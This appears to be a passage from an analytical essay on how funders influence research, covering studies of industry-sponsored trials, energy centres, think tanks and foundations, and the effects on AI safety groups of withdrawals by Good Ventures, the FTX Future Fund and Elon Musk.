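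In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), published by Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, Andreas Lundh and colleagues reviewed 75 papers covering more than 8,000 trials. Their main measure was a risk ratio, the share of industry-sponsored studies that favoured the product divided by the share of other studies that did. For findings on whether a treatment worked, the ratio was 1.27, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.17 to 1.37. At that ratio, if 50 of every 100 other studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 industry-sponsored studies would. For researchers' overall conclusions, the ratio was 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51). Only four papers compared findings on harms, and their interval of 0.64 to 2.93 was too wide to show a difference in either direction.

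Lundh and colleagues then checked whether the industry studies used worse methods. They found no difference between industry and other studies in how researchers assigned patients to treatments, followed them up or chose which outcomes to report. Industry studies were better at blinding, or keeping patients or researchers from knowing who received which treatment. The flaws usually included in checklists for spotting biased trials therefore do not explain the favourable results.

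In six papers that checked whether studies' conclusions matched their results, industry studies matched less often than other studies, with a ratio of 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98). If 90 of every 100 other studies had matching conclusions, about 75 of every 100 industry studies would. This comparison is more revealing because testing only promising drugs could explain a company's better results, but not conclusions that depart from those results. The companies may still have picked researchers who were already inclined to overstate, so the comparison does not prove that money changed anyone's judgement.

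The Cochrane reviewers infer that industry sponsorship leads to more favourable findings through a bias that standard checks miss. They rate the evidence as moderate in quality for results on whether treatments worked and low for conclusions. Part of the difference between industry-sponsored and other trials could arise without bias, because a company has good reason to pay for a large trial only when earlier tests look encouraging, while a university group may test a drug that nobody has much confidence in. Comparing finished trials cannot show how much of the difference comes from this.

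The pattern is also less consistent in smaller fields. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* lists 11 earlier studies of surgical research, five of which found a link between industry money and positive results. Only two of the 11 had searched for trials systematically. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* covers 67 trials of infant formula with added probiotics and similar ingredients, and found no significant link. Positive conclusions were reached in 32 of the 40 industry trials (80 per cent) and 7 of the 11 trials with other declared funding (64 per cent), a ratio of 1.26, which is close to the Cochrane figures. With only 11 trials in the second group, the review could easily have missed an effect of the size that Lundh and colleagues found.

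*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that 92 per cent of the 303 trials funded only by industry favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80 per cent of the 106 funded by industry and other sources. Trials with a company employee among the authors also favoured the product more often. Both percentages are probably higher than for trials in general, since successful trials attract more citations. A company may also prefer to pay the whole cost and involve its own staff when it is most confident of success.

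### Tone

Outside medicine, researchers rarely have thousands of similar trials to compare, so some use software to score the wording of reports. Almond, Du and Papp (2022), in *Favorability towards natural gas relates to funding source of university energy centers*, studied 26 university energy centres in the United States, Britain and Canada. Most of the centres' reports do not go through peer review. The researchers used VADER, a program that applies fixed rules about words to rate text as positive or negative, to score 1,168,194 sentences that mentioned particular energy sources.

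Centres that relied heavily on fossil fuel companies wrote more positively about natural gas than about renewable energy. They were as positive about gas as the American Gas Association, an industry group. Centres less dependent on such money wrote more positively about solar and hydro power than about gas. The fossil-funded centres' reports and tweets were also more positive when they named the companies that funded the centres.

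Jason Bordoff and the economist Geoffrey Heal wrote a detailed reply, *Comments on Almond et al* (2025). Bordoff founded one of the centres in the study, Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy. They point out that VADER scores the mood of a whole sentence, not its attitude to gas. For example, it gives a very positive score to "We are all happy because we got rid of natural gas". They used ChatGPT to classify the attitude to gas in 1,556 sentences from the Columbia centre. VADER had rated 68 per cent positive, but ChatGPT rated only 24 per cent positive and 65 per cent neutral. About a third were not actually sentences. The text with the second-highest score was mostly a list of references about Chinese gas imports.

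These errors show that VADER overstated how warmly the Columbia centre wrote about gas. Bordoff and Heal rescored only one centre, though, so the errors do not disprove the gap between the two groups of centres. If VADER made the same mistakes everywhere, the overall scores would be wrong, but the fossil-funded centres could still have written more warmly about gas than the rest. Rescoring the sentences from all 26 centres with a better tool would settle whether the gap is real.

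A second objection, that the centres study different subjects, is harder to answer. The Columbia centre writes about energy markets and geopolitics, including Russia's cuts to European gas supplies, while many of the centres in the comparison group concentrate on climate change. A report on securing gas for Europe will discuss gas differently from a report on methane leaks, whoever funds it. Bordoff and Heal also note two results that are hard to explain by funding. Centres with less fossil fuel funding were more favourable to oil than those with more, although most of the donor companies earn more from oil than from gas. They also wrote more positively about gas than about wind. A defender of the study could reply that gas matters more than oil to the companies' public case, because its role in the move away from fossil fuels is still disputed.

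The extra positivity towards named funders is harder to explain by subject matter. But a sentence thanking a company for its support would also score as positive, so this result depends partly on whether acknowledgements were scored.

Both sides accept that the study did not identify cause and effect, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *Response to Nature Climate Change article by Almond et al* (2025). A stronger design would follow each centre as its funding changed. Almond, Du and Papp could not easily do that, because many centres published nothing about their funders and very few gave the dates or sizes of gifts. At Columbia, MIT and Stanford, only 23 per cent of reports from 2009 to 2020 explicitly acknowledged a funder. *Response to Nature Climate Change Study* (Bordoff and Heal, 2025), a later and longer paper, concludes that the data do not support the charge against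 their centre. The gap in tone remains plausible but poorly measured, and its cause is unknown.

### Silence

Software can score only published work, so researchers have to ask people what they hold back. In *No such thing as a free donation?*, Egeland and Pelopidas (2022) did this for nuclear weapons policy, where other scholars had already complained of widespread self-censorship. They investigated whether money from arms contractors and from governments that rely on nuclear deterrence was part of the cause.

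One study of nuclear policy analysis examined the funding of influential foreign policy think tanks, mostly in Europe and the United States but also in China, India, Japan, Russia and South Korea. It also drew on interviews with people in the field and with a sponsorship manager at a company that helps to produce nuclear weapon systems. The study concluded that conflicts of interest shape nuclear policy analysis and that readers should be alert to them. Responsible Statecraft's *New study reveals rampant conflicts of interest at think tanks* (2023) emphasises the parts of the study about pressure on critics. The magazine belongs to the Quincy Institute, a think tank that argues for a more restrained US foreign policy and so takes a side in the debate.

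The funding records show who received money from whom. The evidence linking that money to self-censorship comes from the interviews, in which people explain their own decisions or those of colleagues. Someone who left a think tank after a quarrel may be more willing to talk than someone who stayed, and may remember the donor's part in it as larger than it was. Analysts who hope for a government post also have reason to stay close to official opinion, whoever pays their salaries. Because the study looked at funding at only one point in time, it could not compare what the same analysts wrote before and after a donation.

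In *Nuclear Weapons Stakeholders Threaten Independent Analysis*, Egeland and Pelopidas state that their research programme refuses money from nuclear stakeholders. This frees them from the conflict they study but gives them some stake in showing that the refusal matters. Their interviews still provide evidence that a count of publications cannot. If several unconnected people describe dropping the same subject because of the same donor, that is good reason to believe them, although interviews cannot show how common the practice is.

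### Topics and public positions

The studies described so far mostly concern companies or governments with something to protect. The closest evidence on rich individuals comes from American education, where the foundations of Bill Gates and of Eli Broad, who made a fortune in housebuilding and insurance, promoted new ways of judging teachers. Neither foundation had a product to sell in education. Sarah Reckhow and Megan Tompkins-Stange, two scholars of education politics, compared the foundations' grants in 2005 and 2010, studied testimony to Congress about teacher quality, and interviewed foundation officials.

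*Reforming the Education Debate*, published in Stanford Social Innovation Review, found that the foundations it studied began moving money from local education groups to national advocacy in 2008. Grants to local nonprofits fell by 59 per cent after inflation, while grants for national advocacy rose by 140 per cent to nearly $60 million. These figures appear in extracts published by Anthony Cody, a former science teacher and a critic of the Gates Foundation. According to Cody's summary, about 15 per cent of the witnesses on teacher quality came from organisations with Gates funding in 2003, and nearly 60 per cent did in 2011.

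Many of these witnesses supported judging teachers partly by their pupils' test scores, and often cited the same few reports. One Gates official told the researchers that when the foundation commissions a report, "you pretty much know what the report is going to say". The remark suggests that the foundation picked people whose views it knew, though they may all have believed what they wrote.

A later and larger study, Reckhow, Tompkins-Stange and Galey-Horn's *How the Political Economy of Knowledge Production Shapes Education Policy* (2021), also found a link between grants and positions. It used testimony from 2003 to 2015 and 60 interviews with people close to teacher evaluation policy. Witnesses from groups with philanthropic grants were more likely to favour the new evaluation policies. Mentioning research made no difference to whether a witness favoured them. The researchers concluded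 that funders and advocacy groups had pushed for quick adoption of the policies, and that this influenced policymakers but reduced the role of research in the debate.

The researchers measured who testified, who had funded the witnesses' organisations and what the witnesses supported, but they inferred the foundations' influence on policy from timing and interviews. In 2009 the federal government began to encourage states to link teachers' evaluations to test scores, and more than two-thirds of states later made significant changes. But a new administration had just taken office, and its education secretary and several senior officials already had ties to the Gates Foundation. Some of them might have chosen the same policy without the foundation's advocacy grants.

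The education studies also show why counting patrons can be misleading. In *The expanding role of philanthropy in education politics*, Reckhow and Snyder found growing support for national advocacy among the 15 largest education foundations in 2000, 2005 and 2010. Reckhow adds in *More than Patrons* that the Gates, Broad and Walton foundations backed a shared agenda, including charter schools and common national standards. An education researcher who doubted that agenda would have gained little from having several large foundations to apply to.

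*What Gates and Broad Could Have Learned From Ford* (Tompkins-Stange, 2016) contrasts the Gates and Broad foundations with Ford and Kellogg, which directed their grantees less. The four foundations also differ in age and history, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of a living founder. It does show that philanthropic money is too varied to have a single effect. Foundations also fund some of the research on philanthropy. The William T. Grant Foundation's *Financing the Policy Discourse* describes the foundation's grant to Reckhow and Tompkins-Stange to study how foundation-funded research affects policy.

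### Did the money change the recipients?

A foundation can pick groups that already agree with it, so researchers can detect its influence only by comparing the same recipient with and without the money. In *Hall of Mirrors*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021) found US records that allow this comparison. When a federal agency proposes a rule, the public usually has 30 to 60 days to submit comments, which carry names and dates, and the agency must consider them before it issues the final version. Corporate foundations must report every grant above $5,000 to the tax authorities.

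The researchers combined the two sets of records for 892 large companies and about 11,000 nonprofits that had received money from a corporate foundation and had commented at least once between 2003 and 2016. They first asked whether a company and a nonprofit were more likely to comment on the same rule after a gift. Such overlap is rare, occurring in 0.175 per cent of possible combinations of company, nonprofit and year.

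Some of the overlap has nothing to do with influence. A drug company is likely to support health charities, and both will comment on health rules whether or not money passes between them. To remove these shared interests, the researchers estimated an equation that in words looks like this:

overlap = β × recent gift + pair effect + year effect + error

Overlap is 1 if the company and the nonprofit comment on the same rule in a given year, and 0 otherwise. Recent gift is 1 if the company's foundation gave to the nonprofit in that year or the year before. The pair effect takes out everything that stays constant about that particular company and nonprofit, including their shared interests. The number β then shows how much more often the two overlap after a gift than they do at other times. The researchers also tried looser and stricter versions:

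| What the comparison holds constant | Added chance of overlap with a recent gift |
|---|---|
| Year | 1.167 percentage points |
| Year, company and nonprofit | 0.727 percentage points |
| Year and the pair of company and nonprofit | 0.133 percentage points |
| The pair, and how active each side is in each year | 0.080 percentage points |

Nearly nine-tenths of the simple association between gifts and comments disappears when the comparison is limited to the same pair of company and nonprofit, because companies mostly give to nonprofits that already take an interest in the same rules. The remaining increases of 0.133 and 0.080 percentage points are still large relative to the very small baseline chance, raising it by 76 and 46 per cent respectively. In the strictest comparison, gifts made the year after a comment had no such association, as one would expect if the money came before the comment.

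These figures separate selection from influence less cleanly than they appear to. If a company has supported a nonprofit every year, the pair effect removes any lasting influence along with the shared interests. The figures could also overstate influence, because a company may know that a rule is coming and give money to a nonprofit that already agrees with it about the rule. The gift would then precede the comment without changing the nonprofit's position.

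Bertrand and colleagues call this second possibility "comments facilitation" and set it against "comments-for-sale", in which a nonprofit alters its comment in return for support. To tell them apart, they used software to measure how similar the comments' wording was, giving more weight to unusual words. For the same nonprofit and company, comments were 6.1 per cent of a standard deviation closer after a recent gift than at other times. The standard error is 3.5 per cent, so the estimate is only weakly distinguishable from zero. A firmer estimate of 4.7 per cent comes from a comparison that does not hold the pair constant, so it still includes much of the effect of companies choosing like-minded nonprofits.

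Similar words can also carry opposite messages, so the researchers scored how negative each comment was. They found no consistent relationship between recent gifts and agreement in tone, and they take this to mean that recipients were not opposing their donors in similar language. But it also provides no evidence that recipients moved closer to their donors' positions, which is what we would most directly expect if they were selling their comments.

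Individual cases can also be read either way. In 2010 Bank of America gave $150,000 to the Greenlining Institute, which works to widen access to housing and credit for poorer families. The next year the bank and the institute both argued that a proposed mortgage rule would shut out borrowers by requiring large down payments. A group with Greenlining's aims might well have done so without the gift, and the researchers do not allege deceit. Their example from dentistry is harder to explain by selection. An association of children's dentists had described soft drinks as "a significant factor" in tooth decay. After the Coca-Cola Foundation gave it $1 million, it began to call the evidence "unclear". But this is one recipient changing its position on one question, and campaigners and journalists publicise such cases because they are striking.

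The gifts also coincided with more attention from regulators. When a company's recent grantee had commented on the same rule, the agency's published discussion was more similar to the company's comment by about 16 per cent of a standard deviation. In these cases, agencies that usually name commenters also mentioned the company about a third more often. These differences hardly changed when the researchers accounted for the company's lobbying spending. The agency may therefore have treated the nonprofit's comment as independent support for the company's view. That would mislead the agency even if the nonprofit's comment was sincere, because the agency would not know that the company had funded the nonprofit.

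### A philanthropist with no product

These corporate results do not transfer directly to a patron like Dustin Moskovitz. The Cochrane review compares industry studies with all others, including trials that charities and governments paid for. It can show that companies' trials lean further towards the product than the others do, but it could not detect a lean in the comparison group itself. The energy study has a similar limit. A centre that takes no money from oil companies may depend on a donor with strong views about climate change, so the difference in tone could come from either group or both.

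Bertrand and colleagues also had to leave out company executives' personal gifts, which they could not trace. *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020), a companion study, estimates that 6.3 per cent of corporate charitable giving may be politically motivated. That estimate does not apply to private fortunes, because a company's charity follows its business, while a patron may give to a field unrelated to how the fortune was made.

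Whether a finding about corporate funders also applies to wealthy patrons depends on how the effect arises. Some effects require the funder to take part in the research. A drug company can employ a trial's authors and analyse its data, but Coefficient Giving does not write its grantees' papers. The evidence on choosing like-minded recipients is the most applicable, because a funder needs only a preference to do this. Such selection accounts for most of the simple association in the comment data, appears openly in the Gates Foundation's choice of reports, and is the process that Holman and Bruner simulated.

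Companies and patrons may also differ in how strongly they prefer a particular result. A company cannot be pleased to learn that its drug does not work, but a patron who fears a catastrophe from AI could welcome proof that the danger is small, and might then spend the money on something else. The patron's staff and grantees would have more to lose, since their jobs depend on the danger seeming worth studying. However, regulators and patients eventually test a company's claims, while a patron's favourite theory may never face an equivalent test. The evidence on corporate funding is much more relevant to patrons who have a product or an investment to protect, as the Sackler family did with opioids.

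Personal contact with funders can influence researchers. In Inside Climate News' *Fossil Fuel Funding Is ‘Embedded’ Across Academia*, the climate researcher Geoffrey Supran said that at one time all his associations with oil companies had been positive. He called the resulting pull reciprocity bias, a felt duty to return a favour, and added that a conflict of interest does not necessarily imply bias. A grantee can feel the same gratitude towards a philanthropist who has no product to sell.

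Studies of funding in computing are at an earlier stage. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* takes a first step by mapping researchers' ties to industry. In *Funding Sources and Values of NLP Research*, a Stanford student project, Raman, Sarin and Wei used language models to identify who had funded papers on language processing, with 95 per cent accuracy in their best version, and then what each paper treated as valuable. Such software could sort a whole field's papers by funder in a few days. But a company that wants faster translation will fund groups already working on it, so a match between funder and values would not by itself show that the funding had shaped the research, which is also the problem with the energy study.

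Funder influence is in one respect easier to study in AI safety than at the energy centres, because outsiders could use Coefficient's public grants database to compare a group's papers from before and after its first grant. They would need to rate each paper's conclusions without knowing who funded it, and to compare papers on the same question so that they did not mistake a new topic for a changed view. The method would not work for organisations that began with a patron's money, such as the new alignment organisation Resolution, because they have no earlier papers to compare.

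Random assignment would address selection directly. In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers randomly changed how some pollution auditors were chosen and paid, but few patrons would let chance decide a large research grant. The next best option would be for Coefficient to let outside researchers see how its staff had rated applications close to the cut-off. The groups just above and below it would be similar in quality and outlook, but only those above would have received grants. If the two sets of groups reached increasingly different conclusions over the following years, selection would be unlikely to explain the difference.

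## What happens when a patron withdraws?

When a patron withdraws, outsiders can compare the organisation with and without the patron's money. The comparison is rough, because patrons often leave for reasons connected with the organisation. But a withdrawal still shows how much the organisation depended on its patron, and sometimes what the patron disliked.

There have been three large withdrawals from AI safety and related causes. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna changed their minds about part of their giving, Sam Bankman-Fried lost the fortune he was giving away, and Elon Musk left OpenAI after failing to gain control of it.

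### Good Ventures changes its mind

In June 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, announced that it would stop funding "a handful of sub-causes" that made up less than 5 per cent of its annual grantmaking. No focus area would lose as much as 10 per cent, and the foundation expected to keep increasing its funding for the remaining work. It had already told the affected grantees. It apologised to them and said the decision did not reflect the value of their work.

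Good Ventures said it was withdrawing because its leaders were short of time. It had added many causes in a couple of years, and each took more of their attention than it had planned for. It now wanted fewer strategies on which those leaders "feel more bought in", so its stated reasons included conviction as well as time. It also said that the decision was its own and not that of the staff at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Those staff had been interested in funding research on digital minds, which asks whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally, and they now invited other donors to pay for it.

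Good Ventures did not publish a list of the areas it was leaving, so readers of the announcement pieced one together in an online discussion. Their list included digital minds, the welfare of wild animals, the welfare of invertebrates such as farmed shrimp and insects, and possibly gene editing. Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, added much of the rationality community, a network of people interested in clear reasoning and in the risks of AI. When someone asked for more detail, Moskovitz replied that critics use "additional information" as "additional attack surface area". Good Ventures hoped other donors would take over some of the work, but without more detail they could not easily see where the gaps were.

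Five per cent of a large budget is a lot of money to a small organisation. Good Ventures paid for roughly $800 million of the grants that Coefficient directed in 2025. Five per cent of that would be $40 million, about thirteen times what Lightcone spends in a year.

Rethink Priorities, which researches animal welfare among other subjects, was one of the grantees affected. Good Ventures' grants for farmed invertebrates and wild animals had supported much of its work over the previous 18 months, including publications on shrimp and farmed insects. The Navigation Fund, which gives away the fortune of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, promised to sustain the insect work through 2026. The other invertebrate and wild animal projects had no secure funding. Rethink may also have lost significant funding for research on digital sentience. It found some replacement money, but no long-term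 commitments.

Lightcone began losing funding before the announcement. It runs LessWrong, a website where many AI safety researchers publish, and Lighthaven, a conference site in Berkeley. In 2023 Open Philanthropy recommended two grants to Lightcone totalling $2.96 million over two years: $2.59 million for LessWrong and exploratory projects, and a $370,000 "exit grant" for Lightcone's other work. By late 2024 Good Ventures would no longer accept any recommendations to fund Lightcone, as Habryka reported in a fundraising appeal, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*.

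According to Habryka, Open Philanthropy could no longer use Good Ventures' money to fund an organisation that did almost any amount of rationality community-building, even if that was a fraction of its work and there was a strong case for funding the rest. If that is right, Good Ventures withdrew from whole organisations rather than individual projects, so grantees also lost money for work in areas that it still supported. The 5 per cent figure includes the grants that Good Ventures ended, but not any that its staff would otherwise have recommended later.

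Habryka also wrote that, as far as he knew, most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety staff thought LessWrong was well worth funding. He was asking readers for money at the time, so he had an incentive to stress this. But Good Ventures' own statement supports the main point, that the patrons had overruled their advisers' preferences.

### Time, conviction or reputation?

Habryka gave a fuller account of the change in *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025), a podcast episode by Elizabeth Van Nostrand and Timothy Telleen-Lawton. He said that Moskovitz became more concerned about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, which restricted what Open Philanthropy could fund. A project now had to be good and *obviously* low in reputational risk, he said, because staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The hosts warn that the episode is one-sided. Open Philanthropy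 declined to record its own episode but sent a written response, which the hosts read out at the end.

Moskovitz had already answered a similar charge in the discussion of the 2024 announcement. He has since deleted his account, so his comments there appear as anonymous, as do a few by other people. The main replies are still clearly his, because the writer calls the cuts "my decisions", describes grants that he and Tuna made, and contrasts his own view with that of Open Philanthropy's staff. The people replying also call him Dustin.

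Moskovitz accepted that reputation mattered but called "PR risk" an "unnecessarily narrow" explanation of the decision. He wrote that energy, attention, tolerance for stress and political influence were also limited, more so than money. He gave the example of Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney in San Francisco. In 2019 Good Ventures had funded unrelated work by a group that later supported Boudin. Many people in the city blamed Moskovitz for Boudin, although he had not voted for him, and a public clarification helped only a little. For the same reason, he doubted that he could avoid blame by giving a lump sum to an independent regranter.

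The Boudin case suggests that Habryka and Good Ventures disagree less than it first appears. A grant that draws criticism takes up the patron's time, so a patron who wants to save time will avoid such grants. Grantees cannot tell whether the patron wants to save time or avoid criticism, and the patron may not know either.

Neither motive explains every exit. Moskovitz's reason for not funding work on insects was an ordinary disagreement about where money does most good. He wrote that he had thought for a long time about whether to fund it in place of work on chickens, cows or pigs, and nobody had yet convinced him. He was much more critical of the rationality community. He thought it welcomed people with the most fringe opinions so long as they held one true but unpopular view, and he wrote, "I don't want to be responsible for that community anymore". He added that this held even if supporting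 it seemed to do good on balance. Some readers took this as a moral objection that Habryka had recast as a worry about image. Habryka thought Moskovitz had confirmed his account in broad outline but disliked how it sounded.

Both men have something to protect, but Moskovitz's comments are the better evidence about his own motives, partly because they are not flattering. They suggest that he doubted the value of some areas, and that he both disapproved of the rationality community and disliked being associated with it. They also show that he was willing to delegate only so far. He said he could not know all the grantees himself, had disagreed with too many results to trust by default, and did not "sufficiently trust" Open Philanthropy's judgement either.

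Habryka expected the cuts to discourage people from thinking openly about awkward questions, well beyond the groups that lost money. Moskovitz conceded that "there is empirically a chilling effect from my decisions", but said he had not intended it and would try to reduce it. The admission is unusual, since patrons seldom acknowledge that grantees censor themselves. However, Moskovitz was relying on Habryka's reading of how people felt, which he said he trusted more than his own because he did not work in the office, so his concession, though sincere, is not independent evidence of the effect.

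Some of the caution may have come from wrong guesses about what Good Ventures disliked. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, posting as lukeprog, wrote that he kept encountering misconceptions in these communities about what his team would fund and why. At least one reader then wondered whether the absence of Good Ventures from his clarifications was significant. Publishing the list of exits would have cleared up some of the confusion.

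On 1 October 2025, Open Philanthropy announced a partial reversal. Good Ventures was again willing to support work on digital minds. It would also consider, case by case, a wider range of proposals on right-of-centre AI policy and a few smaller areas, such as research on humanity's long-term future. The announcement did not mention invertebrates, wild animals or the rationality community. Open Philanthropy played down the change because by then it was directing more money from other donors and could often fund such work without Good Ventures.

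The reversal is some evidence against the idea that Moskovitz simply avoids anything odd or politically awkward, since digital minds and conservative policy groups are both. But it came 16 months after the exits, so a research group that had let its digital minds staff go in 2024 would have had to rehire them.

### FTX loses its fortune

Lightcone had already lost another large funder by then. The FTX Future Fund began in February 2022 with money from Sam Bankman-Fried and colleagues at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It funded AI safety, pandemic prevention and other work on the long-term future. By the end of June it had made, by its own count, 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. For a few months the field seemed likely to have two patrons of comparable size.

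FTX ran out of money in early November 2022, when customers tried to withdraw deposits that it no longer had. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November and warned that the fund would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised. Bankman-Fried apologised publicly the same day, mainly to FTX's customers, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later.

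Grantees still waiting for promised money lost it within days, and some had already hired staff or signed contracts. FTX's creditors could ask those who had received their grants to return the money, which is known as a clawback. US bankruptcy law allows a failed company's estate to recover certain payments from the two years before it filed, including those it made while insolvent without getting fair value in return. A charity usually gives a donor nothing of equal value, so it can owe the money even if it knew nothing about the fraud. The Future Fund had made almost all its payments within those two years.

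An examiner appointed by the bankruptcy court reported in 2024 that FTX's lawyers had listed more than 1,200 charitable donations by the company and its affiliates. They tried to recover the large ones first. One recipient was the US arm of Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several projects in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and time. It asked the court to approve a settlement of $22.5 million. Habryka pointed out that this was all the money it had received from FTX in 2022, and guessed that Open Philanthropy was covering the cost. Someone replying on the charity's behalf said only that it had already secured the money and that none of its projects would have to contribute.

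Lightcone got better terms but had much smaller reserves. It returned about half of what the Future Fund had given it and spent a further 15 per cent of the original sum on legal fees. That left it with about 35 per cent, although it had spent or committed nearly all of the money before FTX failed. By early 2023 it had run out of money. Habryka wrote that he spent most of his energy that year on the legal defence.

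Lightcone needed money from other patrons to pay a settlement. Open Philanthropy declined to contribute, while Jaan Tallinn and an associated fund provided $1.7 million, partly as an advance on later donations. Tallinn now expects to pay only half of what the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends for Lightcone until he has withheld $1.29 million. The fund would have to recommend $2.58 million before Lightcone received its grants in full again. About half of the fund's recommenders also have to stand aside when Lightcone applies, because they are friends of its staff or have other ties to it.

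FTX's encouragement also left Lightcone with costs after FTX's money was gone. The Future Fund never paid for Lighthaven, but it urged Lightcone to expand aggressively, and Lightcone bought a hotel for $16.5 million and spent about $6 million renovating it. Habryka wrote that he never intended the site to break even because of the funding available at the time. In 2024 it cost $2.6 million in upkeep and interest and earned $1.8 million. He forecast that it would cover its costs in 2025, so the investment may have paid off, but donors had to fill the $800,000 gap in a year when Lightcone had few donors left.

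FTX's collapse may also have contributed to the Good Ventures exits. Moskovitz wrote that when FTX appeared "it felt like plurality was happening", and that after it went he became fixated on the lack of other funders. He also thought effective altruism was becoming less attractive to new donors. With FTX gone, he and Tuna had to do more of the work of answering for these causes, a burden Good Ventures later said it wanted to reduce. If the collapse did contribute, Lightcone's two largest sources of risk, FTX's failure and Good Ventures' withdrawal, were not independent.

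Habryka roughly estimated that two-thirds of Lightcone's funding from 2022 had disappeared by late 2024 and another sixth was going toward the settlement, leaving only a sixth. Lightcone's yearly spending fell from $8 million to $3 million.

### Musk and the control of OpenAI

Elon Musk's dispute with OpenAI concerned who would run the organisation. OpenAI began as a nonprofit research laboratory in December 2015, when its founders announced $1 billion in pledges from Musk and others. In an email that OpenAI later published, Musk had suggested the figure and offered to cover whatever other donors did not provide.

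OpenAI never received the full $1 billion pledged to it, and Musk paid only a small part of that sum. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) puts his contribution at $38 million, while he claimed in court filings to have given $44 million between 2016 and 2020. OpenAI has said it raised more than $90 million from other donors in its nonprofit years, so Musk supplied roughly a third of its donations.

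| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2015 | OpenAI starts as a nonprofit with $1 billion in announced pledges |
| Early 2018 | Musk proposes to take control, the other founders refuse, and he leaves the board |
| March 2019 | OpenAI creates a subsidiary that can take investors' money |
| July 2019 | Microsoft invests $1 billion |
| February 2024 | Musk sues in a California state court, then in federal court that August |
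| October 2025 | OpenAI reorganises, with 26 per cent for the nonprofit and 27 per cent for Microsoft |
| 18 May 2026 | A federal jury finds that Musk sued too late |

In early 2018 Musk proposed either to take a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary or to fold OpenAI into his car company, Tesla. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and the other founders rejected both ideas. Musk left the board in February. He publicly cited a possible conflict of interest with Tesla's work on AI, although later reporting traced his departure to the argument over control.

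Musk's exit probably hurried OpenAI's turn to investors rather than caused it, since OpenAI lost its best-known donor just as its computing costs were rising. Musk's own proposals would also have ended its status as a pure charity, which suggests that all sides already doubted that donations would be enough. Even the full pledge would only have matched Microsoft's first investment, and Microsoft later put in many times that sum.

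Musk's lawsuit accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business without his knowledge. By then he owned a competing AI company, xAI. Press estimates of the amount at stake ranged from $134 billion (The Decoder, *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss*, 2026) to $150 billion (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). In April 2026 he asked that any damages go to OpenAI's nonprofit rather than to him, and that Altman lose his seat on the board.

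The court never decided whether Musk's accusation against OpenAI was true, because the jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reported that, after three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that he had waited too long. He had claimed breach of charitable trust, meaning that OpenAI had misused money given for a charitable purpose, and unjust enrichment, meaning that the defendants had profited unfairly from it.

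Musk filed the federal case on 5 August 2024, so a claim with a three-year limit could cover only harm after 5 August 2021, and one with a two-year limit only harm after 5 August 2022. The American Bazaar gives those cut-off dates for the first two counts and 14 November 2021 for a third. Musk testified that he had come to understand the change in three phases, the last starting around 2022. But The Ringer (2026) recounts that his old emails and tweets, along with draft terms for an investment, suggested he had felt the same way years earlier. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding the same day and said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it.

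Musk immediately said he would appeal and called the result a "calendar technicality", according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* (2026). He is right that neither the judge nor the jury ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose. An appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, is unlikely to settle that question. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* predicts that the appeal judges will keep to a narrow legal point, such as when a reasonable person in Musk's position should have noticed the change.

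The case therefore established little about what a charity owes a departed patron. It did show that a donor who believes a charity has broken its promises cannot wait for years before suing. According to the University of Western Australia article, the case is also a sign of how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce nonprofit rules. State attorneys general usually enforce them. California's attorney general declined to join Musk's suit in April 2025, but later joined Delaware's in negotiating conditions on OpenAI's reorganisation. Musk's rivalry with OpenAI gave him a reason to pursue the case that an ordinary donor would lack, but also made it easier to doubt that he was acting for the charity.

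### Notice, reserves and replacements

The damage from these withdrawals depended much more on how much warning the grantees had, what they had saved, and who was willing to fund them next than on how much of the patron's money was involved. Good Ventures cut less than a twentieth of its giving, yet some research on invertebrates and wild animals was left with no secure funder. OpenAI lost a donor who had supplied about a third of its donations, yet it became one of the most valuable companies in the world.

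| | Good Ventures | FTX Future Fund | Musk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Private notice before the announcement, and an exit grant in Lightcone's case | A few days at most | Payments tailed off over several years |
| Money already paid | Grantees kept it | The estate demanded it back | OpenAI kept it |
| Who paid next | The Navigation Fund, small donors, and often nobody | Tallinn and other patrons, in part | Investors, chiefly Microsoft |

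Advance notice helps a grantee only if it can use the time to raise or save money. Rethink found a new funder for its insect work, which another patron already cared about, but had much more trouble finding one for its work on wild animals. Lightcone had known since 2023 that Open Philanthropy was withdrawing from part of its work, but in late 2024 it had only about $200,000 in the bank, enough to cover about 24 days of its planned spending of $3 million over the next year. Its savings were low partly because of its settlement with FTX, a patron it had lost earlier.

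FTX's grantees needed savings for a different reason: they might have to repay money they had already received. Organisations normally treat a grant as safe once the money arrives, and patrons want it spent promptly on research. After FTX collapsed, the grantees that had spent fastest were the least able to repay. To keep enough in reserve to cover a clawback, they would have had to leave much of the grant unspent for two years, which few patrons would have liked.

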